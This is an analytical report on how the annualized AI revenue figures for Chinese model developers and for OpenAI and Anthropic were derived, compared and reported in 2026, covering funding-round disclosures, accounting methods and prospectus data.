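DeepSeek forgoes revenue by not charging for its app. About 5% of ChatGPT's users paid for it in 2025. If the same share of DeepSeek's users paid Kimi's fee of 59 yuan a month, DeepSeek would earn roughly $690 million a year from them, more than its whole annualized revenue in July. The real amount would probably be lower, because Chinese consumers are used to free apps and DeepSeek would lose some users by charging.

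DeepSeek's API prices were also among the lowest for any major model, even after the August increase, though its margins on API sales are high. To earn more revenue, it would have to raise prices or sell more tokens, and selling more tokens requires computing power that it prefers to use elsewhere.

DeepSeek uses more than 70% of its computing power to train new models and the rest to run existing ones, Zhang reports from the investor meeting. Liang said there that increasing revenue was not a priority. He also said tests had shown DeepSeek's smaller models running well on gaming graphics chips. If DeepSeek can serve customers on those chips, it could sell more without taking advanced chips away from research.

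DeepSeek could afford to think this way for most of its life. Gordon (2026), in *Moonshot, DeepSeek, and the Great Chinese AI IPO Rush*, notes that Liang's hedge fund could have paid for years of research, and that DeepSeek did not take outside money until June 2026. Some reports attribute this to a need to keep researchers, whom rivals were luring away with stock options. But low revenue does limit what DeepSeek can build. Stan quotes Liang as saying that the company "simply can't afford to train the largest models".

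### Numbers from funding rounds

Every figure for these two companies since June came out while they were raising money. Moonshot's $300 million figure came out as one funding round closed and another opened, and its $1 billion figure came out as it sought a $50 billion valuation. Both of DeepSeek's figures came out during its second round. *DeepSeek Raises $12B+, Manus Lands $500M After Its Meta Split* (Peng, 2026) reports that this round had grown from about $7.5 billion to at least $12 billion by October.

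Companies have a good reason to present ARR favorably when they seek investment. Caixin's *China's Tech Sector Catches AI Funding Fever* (2026) reported in May that ARR had become the preferred measure for valuing Chinese model developers. When investors pay about fifty times ARR, as they did for Moonshot, an extra $1 million of revenue in the month used to calculate ARR adds $12 million to ARR and about $600 million to the valuation.

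A company can benefit from this without inventing anything. Like Z.ai and MiniMax, it can choose the period and how to count orders, and it can also stay silent when sales fall. Moonshot's known milestones are all round numbers that its ARR had just passed, as one would expect if it releases figures when the news is good. Such figures can establish that sales reached a certain rate at some point, but not that they stayed there.

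Outright invention is less likely. An investor putting in hundreds of millions of dollars can ask to see records, and a company that misled its backers shortly before a listing would run a serious legal risk. In DeepSeek's first funding round, all the outside investors except a state AI fund had to accept having no votes, but they did get priority access to financial information, according to JRJ's *DeepSeek年化营收突破10亿美元，计划10月底前完成第二轮融资* (2026). The ARR that Z.ai and MiniMax reported up to June also offers some reassurance because it fitted their later accounts reasonably well, but both companies were already public and knew that those accounts would follow.

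A figure doesn't become more reliable when several articles repeat it from the same source. On 24 September, JRJ and Wallstreetcn published almost the same headline within twenty minutes of each other, and Pakistan's The News International published *Chinese AI startup DeepSeek hits $1 billion annualized revenue run rate* (2026) later that day. All three relied on The Information, whose figure came from two anonymous people describing one meeting. Similarly, Epoch's October list puts Moonshot at $1 billion, which agrees with Rhodium's estimate, but both figures probably come from what Moonshot told its investors.

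Press reports can also repeat outdated figures. On 4 September, the headline of a TMTPost article about why Kimi still needed money gave Moonshot's ARR as $300 million, after it had reportedly passed $1 billion. Rhodium's report two weeks later might seem to contradict that headline, but TMTPost's figure was for June and Rhodium's was for August.

### What the stock market listings could reveal

Moonshot is closer to publishing accounts. In July it asked shareholders to approve a Hong Kong listing, which it hoped to complete within six months, and it filed a confidential application around the start of September. TechNode's *Moonshot AI reportedly submits confidential Hong Kong IPO filing* (2026) reported the filing on 3 September, and The Information's *Moonshot AI Files Confidentially for Hong Kong IPO* attributes the news to the Chinese outlet LatePost.

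A confidential filing lets the exchange examine a draft prospectus in private, and the company normally does not have to publish a version until it has passed the exchange's hearing. Moonshot's filing therefore gave its accounts to regulators but not to the public. Moonshot also had to dismantle a corporate structure built around an overseas holding company, and Chinese companies need approval from the mainland securities regulator before they can list in Hong Kong. On 3 November, Huxiu still described both Moonshot and DeepSeek as unlisted and used Rhodium's estimates for their revenue.

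When Moonshot's accounts appear, the first half of 2026 will be the easiest period to check. If revenue was about $8 million in March and $25 million in June, with steady growth before and between those months, the six-month total should be roughly $70 million. A much smaller total would mean that the company had been annualizing short bursts of sales. Confirming the $1 billion figure will require accounts covering at least the third quarter, because K3 came out after the first half ended.

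DeepSeek is further from listing. It plans to list on the STAR Market, Shanghai's board for technology companies. TMTPost's *DeepSeek传筹备IPO，中国AI头部公司融资狂飙* reported in July that DeepSeek aimed to finish its financial statements by the end of December and apply around the turn of the year. Gordon puts the listing in the second quarter of 2027 at the earliest.

DeepSeek was less far along in preparing to go public than September reports that it had hired CITIC Securities suggested. JRJ cites the newspaper 21st Century Business Herald, whose source said that CITIC was carrying out due diligence but had not yet signed a formal agreement to coach the company, a step that comes before a listing application. DeepSeek also had no chief financial officer, though it was reportedly about to hire a partner from the investment firm Hillhouse.

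DeepSeek's 2026 accounts will be a stricter test than Moonshot's first-half figures. If DeepSeek earned $71 million by the end of July, about $60 million in August and $83 million a month from September, its revenue for the year should be around $460 million. A result closer to $200 million would mean that the $1 billion annualized figure reflected a brief peak, or was not a month's recognized sales multiplied by twelve.

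## ByteDance, Alibaba and Kuaishou: AI revenue inside larger companies

ByteDance, Alibaba and Kuaishou account for nearly two-thirds of Rhodium's $10.7 billion estimate. A specialist such as Moonshot earns all its revenue from AI, so only the total is uncertain. The three larger companies earn most of their money from advertising, shopping and other older businesses, so their estimates also depend on which sales are counted as AI. For Alibaba, that choice alone can move the figure from $2.4 billion to $7.3 billion.

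### ByteDance's two $4 billion figures

ByteDance sells access to its models through its cloud division, Volcano Engine. ByteDance is private and has not confirmed any figure for these sales.

iFeng reports that Rhodium estimated ByteDance's annualized AI revenue in July 2026 at $4 billion. Zhang, writing about Epoch AI's October estimates, also puts ByteDance's annualized AI revenue at about $4 billion, and adds that the company recently raised its target for 2026 model-as-a-service (MaaS) sales to $4 billion. The annualized figure and the target can both be right, although they imply different monthly sales.

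An ARR of $4 billion in July means ByteDance sold about $333 million of services that month. A target of $4 billion for 2026 requires the same monthly average, but ByteDance started the year far below that level. Its MaaS revenue in 2025 was about $221 million, or $18 million a month.

If ByteDance's monthly sales rose in equal steps from $50 million in January to $333 million in July, the first half of the year would bring in about $1 billion. If sales then stayed at July's level, revenue for the year would be $3 billion, a quarter below the $4 billion target. To reach the target, ByteDance would have to average about $530 million a month from August to December, which is an ARR of $6.4 billion. If sales instead kept rising by the same amount each month, revenue for the year would be about $3.7 billion. Because July falls in the middle of the year, a company growing in even steps will have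 a July ARR close to its revenue for the whole year.

Somebody may have reported the target as a run rate, or the reverse, but the target's history makes the July figure plausible. Cheng Zi (2026) reports in *ByteDance raises Volcano Engine’s MaaS revenue target on Seedance 2.0 growth* that the target was 10 billion yuan ($1.5 billion) at the end of 2025 and 15 billion yuan ($2.2 billion) in April. Volcano Engine's president, Tan Dai, said after a company conference in June that it had gone up again, but would not give a number. The April target required average sales of about $184 million a month, and ByteDance would hardly have nearly doubled it unless sales were already running well above that pace. Rhodium's $4 billion is best cited as a July run rate.

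The $221 million revenue figure for 2025 probably comes from the Chinese business site 36Kr. Zhang gives it in the same sentence as data from IDC, a market research firm, so it reads like IDC's number. But Cheng Zi gives the same amount, 1.5 billion yuan, in an article based on 36Kr's reporting, without mentioning IDC. IDC estimated that Volcano Engine had 49.5% of model use on China's public clouds in 2025, measured in tokens.

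Tan told 36Kr that Seedance, ByteDance's video generation model, made up more than half of MaaS sales and that almost half of Seedance's business was overseas (Cheng Zi, *Volcano Engine bets better models, not lower prices*, 2026). If those shares still held in July, Seedance's annualized revenue that month was more than $2 billion, perhaps half of it from abroad. Customers seem to use Seedance mainly for work, since Tan said its weekday load was more than twice its weekend load.

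ByteDance's lead over the other Chinese companies therefore depends heavily on Seedance, a kind of product that DeepSeek and Moonshot do not sell. So the $4 billion is weaker evidence of how well ByteDance's language models compete with ChatGPT and Claude. Tan expects language models to become the larger business eventually, but said Seedance sells more for now.

ByteDance's chatbot, Doubao, has more than 200 million daily users but brings in less than 1 million yuan ($150,000) a day, mostly from shopping commissions, according to Huxiu. That is about $54 million a year, so including or excluding Doubao would change ByteDance's total by little more than 1%.

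### Alibaba's narrow and wide measures

Alibaba's $2.4 billion is easier to trace, and Rhodium almost certainly converted it from the company's own number. On Alibaba's earnings call on 20 August, chief executive Eddie Wu said that the ARR of its "model and application services, including MaaS" had passed 16 billion yuan, according to StatementDog's transcript, *阿里巴巴 (BABA) 2027 Q1 法說會逐字稿*. That is $2.36 billion at the exchange rate in Alibaba's results.

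Wu also gave a much larger figure on the call, 49.5 billion yuan ($7.3 billion) for "AI-related products". It annualizes the 12.4 billion yuan ($1.82 billion) in AI-related product revenue that Alibaba's *Announcement of the June Quarter 2026 Results* (2026) reports for April to June. This period is labeled the first quarter of 2027 in the transcript's title because Alibaba's financial year starts in April.

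The wider measure covers MaaS, AI applications, and computing power that customers rent for AI. The narrower one leaves out the rented computing power. If a car company rents Alibaba's processors to train its driving software, its payments count toward the $7.3 billion but not the $2.4 billion. If a developer pays by the token to use Qwen, Alibaba's family of models, those payments count toward both.

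| Alibaba measure | Period | Amount | Annualized |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model and application services | August 2026 | already an ARR | $2.4 billion |
| AI-related products | April–June 2026 | $1.82 billion | $7.3 billion |
| All AI cloud and computing services | April–June 2026 | $7.14 billion | $28.6 billion |
| AI labs and applications | April–June 2026 | $492 million | $2.0 billion |

The last row is a separate division that includes the Qwen app and QwenWork, an AI agent for office tasks. Its annualized revenue is close to $2.4 billion, so the two are easy to confuse. Some application sales may belong to both.

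Models and applications brought in about 22% of Alibaba's AI revenue, and renting out computing power must have supplied most of the rest. This share compares the $2.4 billion August figure for models and applications with AI revenue for the quarter that includes August. AI-related product revenue rose to 17.9 billion yuan that quarter, Cheng Zijiao (2026) reports in *连续13个季度三位数增长，阿里AI商业化进入收获期* for the Beijing News. That annualizes to about 72 billion yuan, or $10.6 billion at the earlier exchange rate. Using the previous quarter's $7.3 billion instead would overstate the share at a third.

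Alibaba has used two labels for the smaller figure, 16 billion yuan. Wu's prepared remarks used "model and application services", which is also how Alibaba Cloud had framed its goals in May. That category included its Model Studio platform. Later in the August call, an executive described the same figure as the ARR of the MaaS business alone. The broader label is safer to use.

The $2.4 billion also includes revenue from models other than Qwen. Bamboo Works' *Where China’s AI models really make money* reports that Model Studio, known in Chinese as Bailian, also sells models from Z.ai, MiniMax and DeepSeek. Alibaba's management said that its own models still produced most of the platform's revenue but that the amount from other companies' models was "not small".

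Alibaba expects this ARR to reach 30 billion yuan ($4.4 billion) by the end of 2026, which would require growth of about 17% a month from August. It had expected ARR to pass 10 billion yuan in the June quarter. If ARR only just passed that level, it then rose by 60% in under two months, so the year-end goal looks cautious.

### Whether the figures include cloud computing

Press accounts disagree about what the ByteDance and Alibaba figures cover. Zhang writes that they mainly reflect MaaS revenue, not all of the companies' AI business. EconoTimes reports that they also cover cloud computing and other related businesses. Both articles describe the later six-firm estimate, but its figures for these two companies are the same as Rhodium's.

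Zhang is right about Alibaba, because $2.4 billion is too small to include cloud computing. Adding only the revenue from computing power that customers rent for AI would raise it to at least $7.3 billion, and adding all cloud revenue would raise it to about $29 billion. ByteDance publishes no accounts that would show whether its $4 billion also excludes cloud computing, but the figure is consistent with the series of MaaS targets that began at 10 billion yuan.

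EconoTimes may have misread a statement that both companies also earn money from cloud computing. The confusion may also come from token prices, which include the cost of the computing power needed to produce the tokens, as Bamboo Works notes about Model Studio. That is true of any API, including OpenAI's, and does not turn token sales into cloud computing revenue in the usual sense.

The narrower measure is also better for an industry total because it avoids counting the same money twice. Rhodium describes developers such as Z.ai and MiniMax as major customers for the big cloud companies' computing power. If a programmer pays Z.ai $100 and Z.ai spends $60 of it on rented processors at Alibaba, AI revenue under the wider measure would be $160, although customers outside the industry paid only $100.

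The narrower measure reduces this double counting but may not remove it. Alibaba could owe Z.ai part of what it earns from selling Z.ai's models, and both companies might include that money in their ARR. According to Huxiu, Rhodium warns that such payments between Chinese companies only redistribute existing revenue.

Replacing Alibaba's $2.4 billion with $7.3 billion would raise Rhodium's total to $15.6 billion, or about 15% of the figure for OpenAI and Anthropic instead of 10%. The change in definition would put Alibaba ahead of ByteDance but would affect the comparison with the United States much less.

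### Kuaishou and the missing $400 million

Subtracting the other six companies' figures from the total left about $400 million for Kuaishou's Kling. Kling was probably earning somewhat more, and rounding can explain the difference.

Huxiu's account of the Rhodium report dates Kling's ARR to March 2026, making it the oldest figure in the total. Other sources help to estimate its size. Kuaishou's *Kling AI annualized revenue run rate hits USD240 million in December 2025* (2026) puts Kling's December revenue at just over $20 million. Its first-quarter revenue was 650 million yuan, or about $95 million. If sales grew at a steady rate from December, they would have reached about $39 million in March, an ARR of roughly $460 million. Sacra, a technology research firm, puts the March figure at $500 million.

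Some of the other six figures are rounded up. Alibaba's 16 billion yuan is $2.36 billion, and DeepSeek's "$500 million" was probably closer to $454 million. Correcting these two raises the remainder from $400 million to about $490 million, almost exactly what Kling seems to have earned. With the higher figure for Z.ai, the remainder would be about $290 million, which strengthens the case that Rhodium used the lower one.

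Using an older figure for Kling barely affects the total. ContentGrip's *Kling’s $126M quarter turns the AI-video race into a revenue contest* converts Kling's second-quarter revenue to $126.5 million. Annualized, that is only slightly more than Sacra's estimate for March.

Sacra says Kling earns revenue from consumer subscriptions, credits that users buy to generate videos, and contracts with companies and developers. ByteDance has a similar consumer product, Dreamina, but IDC's MaaS statistics exclude it, according to KrASIA's *How ByteDance’s Volcano Engine holds nearly half of China’s MaaS market*. If ByteDance's $4 billion follows the same definition, Rhodium counted consumer spending on AI video at Kuaishou but not at ByteDance.

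Three-quarters of Kling's ARR in March came from customers outside China, according to Huxiu. Kling and Seedance together probably account for at least $2.5 billion of Rhodium's total. If so, nearly a quarter of what the press calls revenue from Chinese AI models comes from video generation, much of it earned abroad.

### Advertising that AI brings in

AI also increases sales that none of these figures include. The clearest example is short dramas, series with episodes a minute or two long that people watch on their phones. Zhang reports that producers released about 128,000 in the first quarter of 2026, compared with about 33,000 in all of 2025, and that AI generated more than 95% of the new ones.

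A studio might pay Volcano Engine to generate scenes with Seedance, which is MaaS revenue and belongs in the $4 billion. The studio then buys advertising on Douyin, ByteDance's Chinese version of TikTok, to find an audience for its drama among thousands of competing series. ByteDance records that second payment as advertising revenue, even though the drama might not exist without cheap AI video.

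The second payment can be larger than the first. An industry source cited by Zhang said advertisers spent about 120 million yuan ($18 million) a day on AI short dramas across ByteDance's platforms at the peak. ByteDance's July ARR for all its MaaS sales works out to about $11 million a day.

Multiplying the peak by 365 gives $6.5 billion, which overstates annual spending because spending was lower on other days. The peak figure also comes from one unnamed person. ByteDance would have received some of the money without AI, because studios also advertised dramas with human actors. Only the advertising that AI added is AI income, and nobody outside the company can measure it.

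Tencent, which owns the messaging app WeChat, raises the same problem on a larger scale. Its advertising revenue rose 22% from a year earlier to 43.6 billion yuan in the second quarter of 2026, an increase of about 7.9 billion yuan, or $4.6 billion annualized. The company credited AI with making advertisements more effective and raising their price. If AI caused half of that growth, it would be worth about as much to Tencent as model and application services are to Alibaba. Huxiu points out that ARR charts include none of this revenue.

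Alibaba also benefits from AI through its cloud business. Wu told analysts that AI agents increase demand for ordinary processors, storage and databases as well as for models. Alibaba gives away the weights of many Qwen models partly to encourage this demand, since a company that downloads one still needs somewhere to run it. Even the $7.3 billion measure excludes sales of ordinary cloud services.

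### Tencent, Baidu and other absent companies

Rhodium's total includes no revenue for Tencent, Baidu or Huawei, although all three sell access to models through their clouds and the report examines Tencent's and Baidu's spending and cash flow in detail. Rhodium may have had no comparable figures. Much of Tencent's AI income is part of its advertising revenue, and Baidu's founder, Robin Li, said in May that model subscriptions were becoming less important than agents and applications.

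IDC's market data allows a rough estimate of the revenue missing from Rhodium's total. Volcano Engine handled 49.5% of the tokens on China's public clouds in 2025, and KrASIA reports that its share of revenue was a few percentage points lower. If Volcano Engine had 46% of revenue and $4 billion of sales, its competitors together would have about $4.7 billion. Rhodium's total already includes Alibaba's $2.4 billion, which leaves at most about $2.3 billion for Tencent, Baidu, Huawei and everyone else.

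The true amount is probably smaller, because a large part of ByteDance's $4 billion comes from outside the Chinese market that IDC measures. The shares are also from 2025, before Seedance 2.0 changed ByteDance's business. Even adding the whole $2.3 billion would bring the Chinese total to only $13 billion, about an eighth of the revenue Rhodium used for OpenAI and Anthropic.

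## OpenAI at $40 billion and Anthropic at $65 billion: the American side of the comparison

Rhodium's $105 billion for the United States is the sum of two figures that Bloomberg reported within days of each other in August 2026, when neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had published accounts. Anthropic has since published accounts that support its $65 billion figure, while OpenAI's $40 billion is still based on press reports. The two companies also count sales through cloud companies differently, so the sum mixes two methods.

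### Where the two figures come from

Anthropic's annualized revenue, or "run rate", had passed $65 billion by the end of July, according to Reuters' *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says* (2026). A person familiar with the matter told Reuters that Anthropic had given investors the number in a regular financial update. Reuters published its report on 17 August, after Bloomberg had published the number earlier that day.

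OpenAI's figure appeared three days before that. PYMNTS's *OpenAI's Revenue Run Rate Tops $40 Billion as IPO Nears* (2026) put the company's annualized revenue at more than $40 billion, roughly double the level at the end of 2025. Luna (2026), in *OpenAI verso 40 miliardi di ricavi annualizzati*, cites Bloomberg for the number and attributes the growth to coding software, subscriptions and advertising.

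The $40 billion figure for OpenAI most likely reflects July or early August. According to a Wallstreetcn headline from 30 July, OpenAI's finance chief told staff that July had exceeded the whole second quarter, apparently in annualized revenue added.

Rhodium probably took both numbers from these reports, since the figures match and the next widely reported OpenAI figure did not come out until 29 September. Both are minimums, because the reports said "more than". They cover roughly the same weeks as Rhodium's figures for ByteDance, Alibaba, Z.ai, Moonshot and MiniMax, so differences in date have little effect on the comparison.

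| Date | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2025 | about $20 billion | about $9 billion |
| February 2026 | – | $14 billion |
| Late May 2026 | – | $47 billion |
| July or early August 2026 | over $40 billion | over $65 billion |
| September 2026 | about $50 billion | about $70 billion, judging by its accounts |
| End of October 2026 | – | $81 billion |
| End of 2026, expected | $70 billion | over $100 billion |

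Anthropic itself announced its February and May figures with its funding rounds in those months, according to Augment's investment-site page *Anthropic's S-1*.

The software developer Willison (2026) quotes Karen Kwok of Reuters Breakingviews, whose source said Anthropic calculates annualized revenue in two parts. The company takes its last 28 days of sales to customers who pay by use, multiplies them by 13, and adds twelve times its monthly subscription income. For example, $4 billion of pay-by-use sales in 28 days and $1.1 billion a month from subscribers would give $52 billion plus $13.2 billion, or about $65 billion.

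This method is slightly more conservative than the usual one. It counts thirteen 28-day periods, or 364 days. Multiplying a 31-day month by 12 would count 372 days and raise the usage part by about 2%.

### When a cloud company sells the model

Many businesses buy AI models through a cloud company they already use, such as Amazon, Google or Microsoft. The customer pays the cloud company, which keeps part of the money. The developer can then report the whole payment as revenue and the cloud company's share as a cost, which is called gross reporting, or report only the money it receives, which is called net reporting.

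Suppose a customer pays $100 and the cloud company passes on $20 to the developer. The developer ends up with $20 either way, but it reports $100 of revenue and $80 of costs if it uses gross accounting, and $20 of revenue if it uses net.

Anthropic reports revenue gross, while OpenAI reports certain partner sales net, according to Mills (2026) in the Axios article *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*. Both methods comply with American accounting rules. Francine McKenna, an accounting professor, told Mills that the choice depends on how each company sees its role in the sale, including who controls the customer relationship and who is responsible for delivering the product.

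The $20 in the example is realistic for OpenAI. *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* (Patience, 2026) puts OpenAI's revenue at about 20 cents for each dollar sold through a cloud partner. Anthropic counts the full dollar and records the partner's share as a sales and marketing expense.

The difference led to a public reporting error. On 29 September, Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* that OpenAI's ARR was nearing $70 billion, then corrected the figure to $50 billion nine days later. The higher number came from material for investors, who had wanted an OpenAI figure calculated by Anthropic's method.

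If OpenAI records 20% of its partners' sales, the missing $20 billion is the other 80%, so customers were spending about $25 billion a year on OpenAI's models through partners. OpenAI counted $5 billion of that, plus $45 billion from its direct customers. This rough estimate assumes that Patience's figure of 20 cents on the dollar applies to all the partner sales that OpenAI reports net.

Gross reporting therefore raised OpenAI's September figure by about 40%. The same adjustment would raise August's $40 billion to $56 billion, though partner sales may have been a smaller part of the business then. Mills reported that sales to companies had more than doubled since July.

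Converting Anthropic's figure to a net basis is harder. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* that nearly half of the company's revenue comes through the marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, so the result depends on how much of those sales the cloud companies keep. Anthropic's $65 billion would fall to about $59 billion if they kept 20%, and to about $39 billion if they kept 80%, as OpenAI's partners seem to. The 80% case is probably too severe, because Anthropic would have a weak claim to be the main seller if it kept only a fifth of the money.

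Rhodium's American total of $105 billion combines OpenAI's net revenue with Anthropic's gross revenue. Counting both companies' revenue gross would give about $121 billion, and counting both net would give between $79 billion and $99 billion. Depending on the method, the Chinese total would be between 9% and 14% of the American one.

The choice of method matters more for ranking the two American companies. Rhodium's figures put Anthropic more than 60% ahead of OpenAI. In September, when both were measured by gross revenue, they were about level at $70 billion.

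It matters little for the Chinese developers, which in August earned hardly anything from cloud companies' sales of their models.

### Anthropic's accounts

Anthropic filed to go public on 26 October 2026. Its S-1 prospectus reports revenue of $16.3 billion for the first half of the year, compared with $1.2 billion a year earlier. The $65 billion in Rhodium's comparison is about four times the revenue the company recognized in those six months.

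Growth explains the difference. When revenue rises steadily, four times a quarter's revenue should be close to the annualized revenue in the middle of that quarter. Anthropic's numbers fit this pattern closely.

| Quarter of 2026 | Recognized revenue | Multiplied by four | Annualized revenue Anthropic gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | $4.7 billion | $19 billion | $14 billion in February |
| Second | $11.6 billion | $46 billion | $47 billion in late May |
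| Third | $17 billion | $68 billion | over $65 billion at the end of July |

The second quarter is the best check because its midpoint was mid-May, and the late-May figure, which covers the previous 28 days, is also centered on mid-May. The two numbers differ by about 1%. The February figure looks low compared with first-quarter revenue, but it covers the early part of a quarter in which sales were rising very fast.

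*Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) describes the updated prospectus that contains Anthropic's third-quarter revenue. That quarter includes the month on which the $65 billion figure is based, so the figure now has better support than most of Rhodium's estimates for the Chinese companies, including Z.ai and MiniMax, whose accounts stop at June.

In mid-August, Yang Chen's *Anthropic 7月年化营收据称超650亿美元，较去年年底增超7倍* reported leaked figures for Anthropic's revenue: $4.73 billion in the first quarter and a preliminary total of more than $11.5 billion in the second. The prospectus confirmed both to within rounding.

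A prospectus is strong evidence of a company's revenue because misstating it there exposes the company to lawsuits and penalties. However, the cover of Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) says that the US Securities and Exchange Commission has not judged whether the document is accurate or adequate.

According to its prospectus, Anthropic recognized about $33 billion in revenue in the first nine months of 2026. If sales stayed at October's level for the rest of the year, the 2026 total would be about $54 billion, which is less than the $65 billion used in the comparison.

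Some of Anthropic's revenue may not last. The company estimated that 5% to 7% of this year's revenue came from customers it later found to be breaking its usage policies. At July's rate, that would be $3.3 billion to $4.6 billion a year, about as much as Rhodium's estimate for ByteDance. The five largest customers supplied about a quarter of revenue in the first nine months. Price cuts on new models and contract discounts reduced revenue growth by about $600 million between the second and third quarters.

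OpenAI has no comparable public filing. It had submitted listing documents confidentially by August, according to Yang, so regulators could examine its accounts but outsiders could not. Readers therefore had no accounts to check when the best-known estimate of OpenAI's revenue was too high by $20 billion for the nine days before the October correction. That error was almost twice Rhodium's total for China.

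### What has changed since September

Rhodium's American total of $105 billion was already out of date when it appeared on 17 September. OpenAI's annualized revenue was close to $50 billion that month, and Anthropic's was probably around $70 billion. Anthropic's July sales were about $5.4 billion, which leaves $11.6 billion of its third-quarter revenue for August and September, or $5.8 billion a month. Together the two companies had annualized revenue of about $120 billion.

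Anthropic's growth then sped up. The figure in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026) comes from a filing with the regulator, making it the best-documented recent number for either company. It implies revenue of about $6.75 billion a month, 16% above the average for August and September. Ehsan (2026), in *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped to an $81 Billion*, calls this a startling one-month surge and cites a warning in the same filing that growth may slow sharply.

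Growth had slowed before October. Revenue rose 144% from the first quarter to the second, and then 47% from the second to the third.

The New York Times reported that Anthropic expected to pass $100 billion in annualized revenue by the end of 2026. To get there from $81 billion, Anthropic would have to grow about 11% a month in November and December, up from an average of about 8% a month between the end of July and the end of October.

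OpenAI expects to reach $70 billion in annualized revenue by the end of the year, according to a Bloomberg report cited in *OpenAI revenue gap came from ‘OpenAI’s own investors’* (Dina, 2026). The news came out a day after the correction, and *OpenAI tries to reassure investors with annualized revenue target* (Rao, 2026) treats it as an effort to calm investors. Reaching the target from $50 billion in September requires growth of about 12% a month.

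Two different $70 billion figures for OpenAI are therefore in circulation. One is for September and counts partner sales gross. The other is a forecast for December and almost certainly uses OpenAI's normal net method, because with a gross target of $70 billion OpenAI would have been promising investors almost no growth. A $70 billion figure for OpenAI is ambiguous unless the month and method are given.

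### The American companies left out

Rhodium's comparison includes OpenAI and Anthropic but leaves out Google (which makes the Gemini models), Microsoft (which sells AI assistants and cloud access to models), Meta, and SpaceX's AI division (which makes Grok). It does include large Chinese technology groups such as ByteDance and Alibaba, whose closest American counterparts are Google and Microsoft.

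Adding the missing companies could count some revenue twice. If a business buys $100 of Claude through Google's cloud, Anthropic's revenue already includes the $100, so counting it again as Google's AI revenue would inflate the total. OpenAI's sales through partners are undercounted, because about $80 of every $100 goes to the partner and appears nowhere in Rhodium's figures. In September that uncounted part was worth about $20 billion a year, nearly double the combined revenue of all seven Chinese businesses.

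Like Tencent, Meta would be hard to include because much of what it gains from AI probably appears as advertising revenue. OpenAI's advertising is easier to count as AI revenue because the company sells it alongside a product that exists only because of AI. Luna's account suggests that the $40 billion includes this advertising, much as MiniMax's figure includes advertising on Talkie.

The comparison sets the mid-2026 sales of the two leading American model developers against those of nearly every large Chinese seller of models. It understates the gap between the two countries because the Chinese total is fairly complete, while the American total covers only two companies. It also understates the gap between specialist developers because ByteDance and Alibaba, which are not specialists, account for most of the Chinese total.

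## The later total of $11 billion for six Chinese firms

In November 2026 several news outlets reported that six Chinese firms had annualized AI revenue of $11 billion, compared with $105 billion for OpenAI and Anthropic. The $11 billion figure almost certainly comes from a report that Epoch AI published on 6 October, although Rhodium's $10.7 billion rounds to the same number. Epoch left out Kuaishou and used later figures for Z.ai and DeepSeek, but its other inputs were the same as Rhodium's.

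### Epoch AI's October report

Cheryl Wu and Anson Ho wrote *How do Chinese AI companies make money?*, which appears in *Leading AI companies*, Epoch AI's list of its data and research. They focused mainly on business models and examined five sources of income: consumer apps, access to models, work for companies and governments, licensing fees, and indirect gains through cloud computing and advertising.

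Epoch's summary puts the AI revenue of China's six leading firms at about 10% of OpenAI and Anthropic's, but gives no dollar total. Zhang lists the underlying figures: $4 billion for ByteDance, $2.4 billion for Alibaba, $1.8 billion for Z.ai, $1 billion each for Moonshot and DeepSeek, and $0.8 billion for MiniMax. These add up to $11.0 billion, although Zhang describes the sum as around $10 billion.

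Epoch AI also keeps a database of AI companies' revenue. It says it converts company disclosures and media reports into annualized figures on a common basis. Wu and Ho probably worked in much the same way, because all of their six Chinese figures except ByteDance's match a known disclosure or press report.

The American total of $105 billion predates the October report. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026), published on 27 August, added "over $40 billion" for OpenAI to a reported $65 billion for Anthropic. It appeared in an Epoch newsletter that publishes more informal pieces and represents only its authors' views, about two weeks before Tian and Wright apparently finished their text for Rhodium. Rhodium may have taken the sum from Epoch, or both may have added up the same press figures.

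### Whether the November reports used it

EconoTimes published the $11 billion total on 10 November without naming a source. Three days later, *Çinli yapay zekâ şirketlerinin geliri ABD’li iki rakibinin onda biri düzeyinde* (2026), an article in the Turkish newspaper Yeni Akit credited to the agency AA, gave the same two totals and described them as estimates for September 2026.

The number of firms and the date suggest that the $11 billion total comes from Epoch rather than Rhodium. Rhodium's total of $10.7 billion also rounds to $11 billion, but it covers seven firms. Without Kuaishou, it falls to $10.3 billion, which rounds to $10 billion. The September date fits Epoch's report, whereas Rhodium's figures run from March to August.

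Another clue is EconoTimes's mistaken statement that the Alibaba and ByteDance figures also covered cloud computing. EconoTimes, or an article it relied on, probably garbled a note about the scope of those figures in Zhang's account of Epoch's report.

However, EconoTimes included usage data for 16 September that differ from those in accounts of Epoch's report, so it must have had at least one other source. The revenue figures most likely came from Epoch, perhaps through another article.

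Earlier coverage named Epoch. The South China Morning Post, which Alibaba owns, reported the one-tenth ratio in October and listed all six firms. The Russian site InoSMI translated the article under a headline about China breaking America's "greedy monopoly", although the article was about how little Chinese developers earn from models that other companies host.

EconoTimes's headline calls the $11 billion "annual revenue", while Yeni Akit correctly calls it annualized.

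### From $10.7 billion to $11 billion

Three changes turn Rhodium's total of $10.7 billion into Epoch's $11.0 billion. Removing Kuaishou's revenue of about $0.4 billion lowers the total to $10.3 billion. Raising Z.ai from $1.6 billion to $1.8 billion, the figure the company gave investors in September, brings it to $10.5 billion. Raising DeepSeek from $0.5 billion to the $1 billion reported after Rhodium's study came out brings it to $11.0 billion.

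Less rounded figures for Kuaishou ($0.49 billion), Alibaba ($2.36 billion) and DeepSeek ($0.45 billion) give nearly the same result. The total starts at $10.7 billion, falls to $10.2 billion, rises to $10.4 billion and ends just under $11 billion.

China Money Network's *Chinese AI Models Lag Behind U.S. Rivals in Revenue* (2026) already had the higher figure for Z.ai and omitted Kuaishou, so the whole difference between its figures and Epoch's comes from DeepSeek. Readers who know Rhodium's figures only from the press may therefore need only the DeepSeek change, not all three.

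The increase from $10.7 billion to $11 billion therefore reflects different inputs and coverage, not growth between two dates. Treating it as growth would imply that Chinese AI revenue rose only 3% in the two months between the September and November headlines. That would be a sharp slowdown, since Huxiu's tally for the main Chinese model companies more than doubled between March and the end of August, or grew roughly 15% a month.

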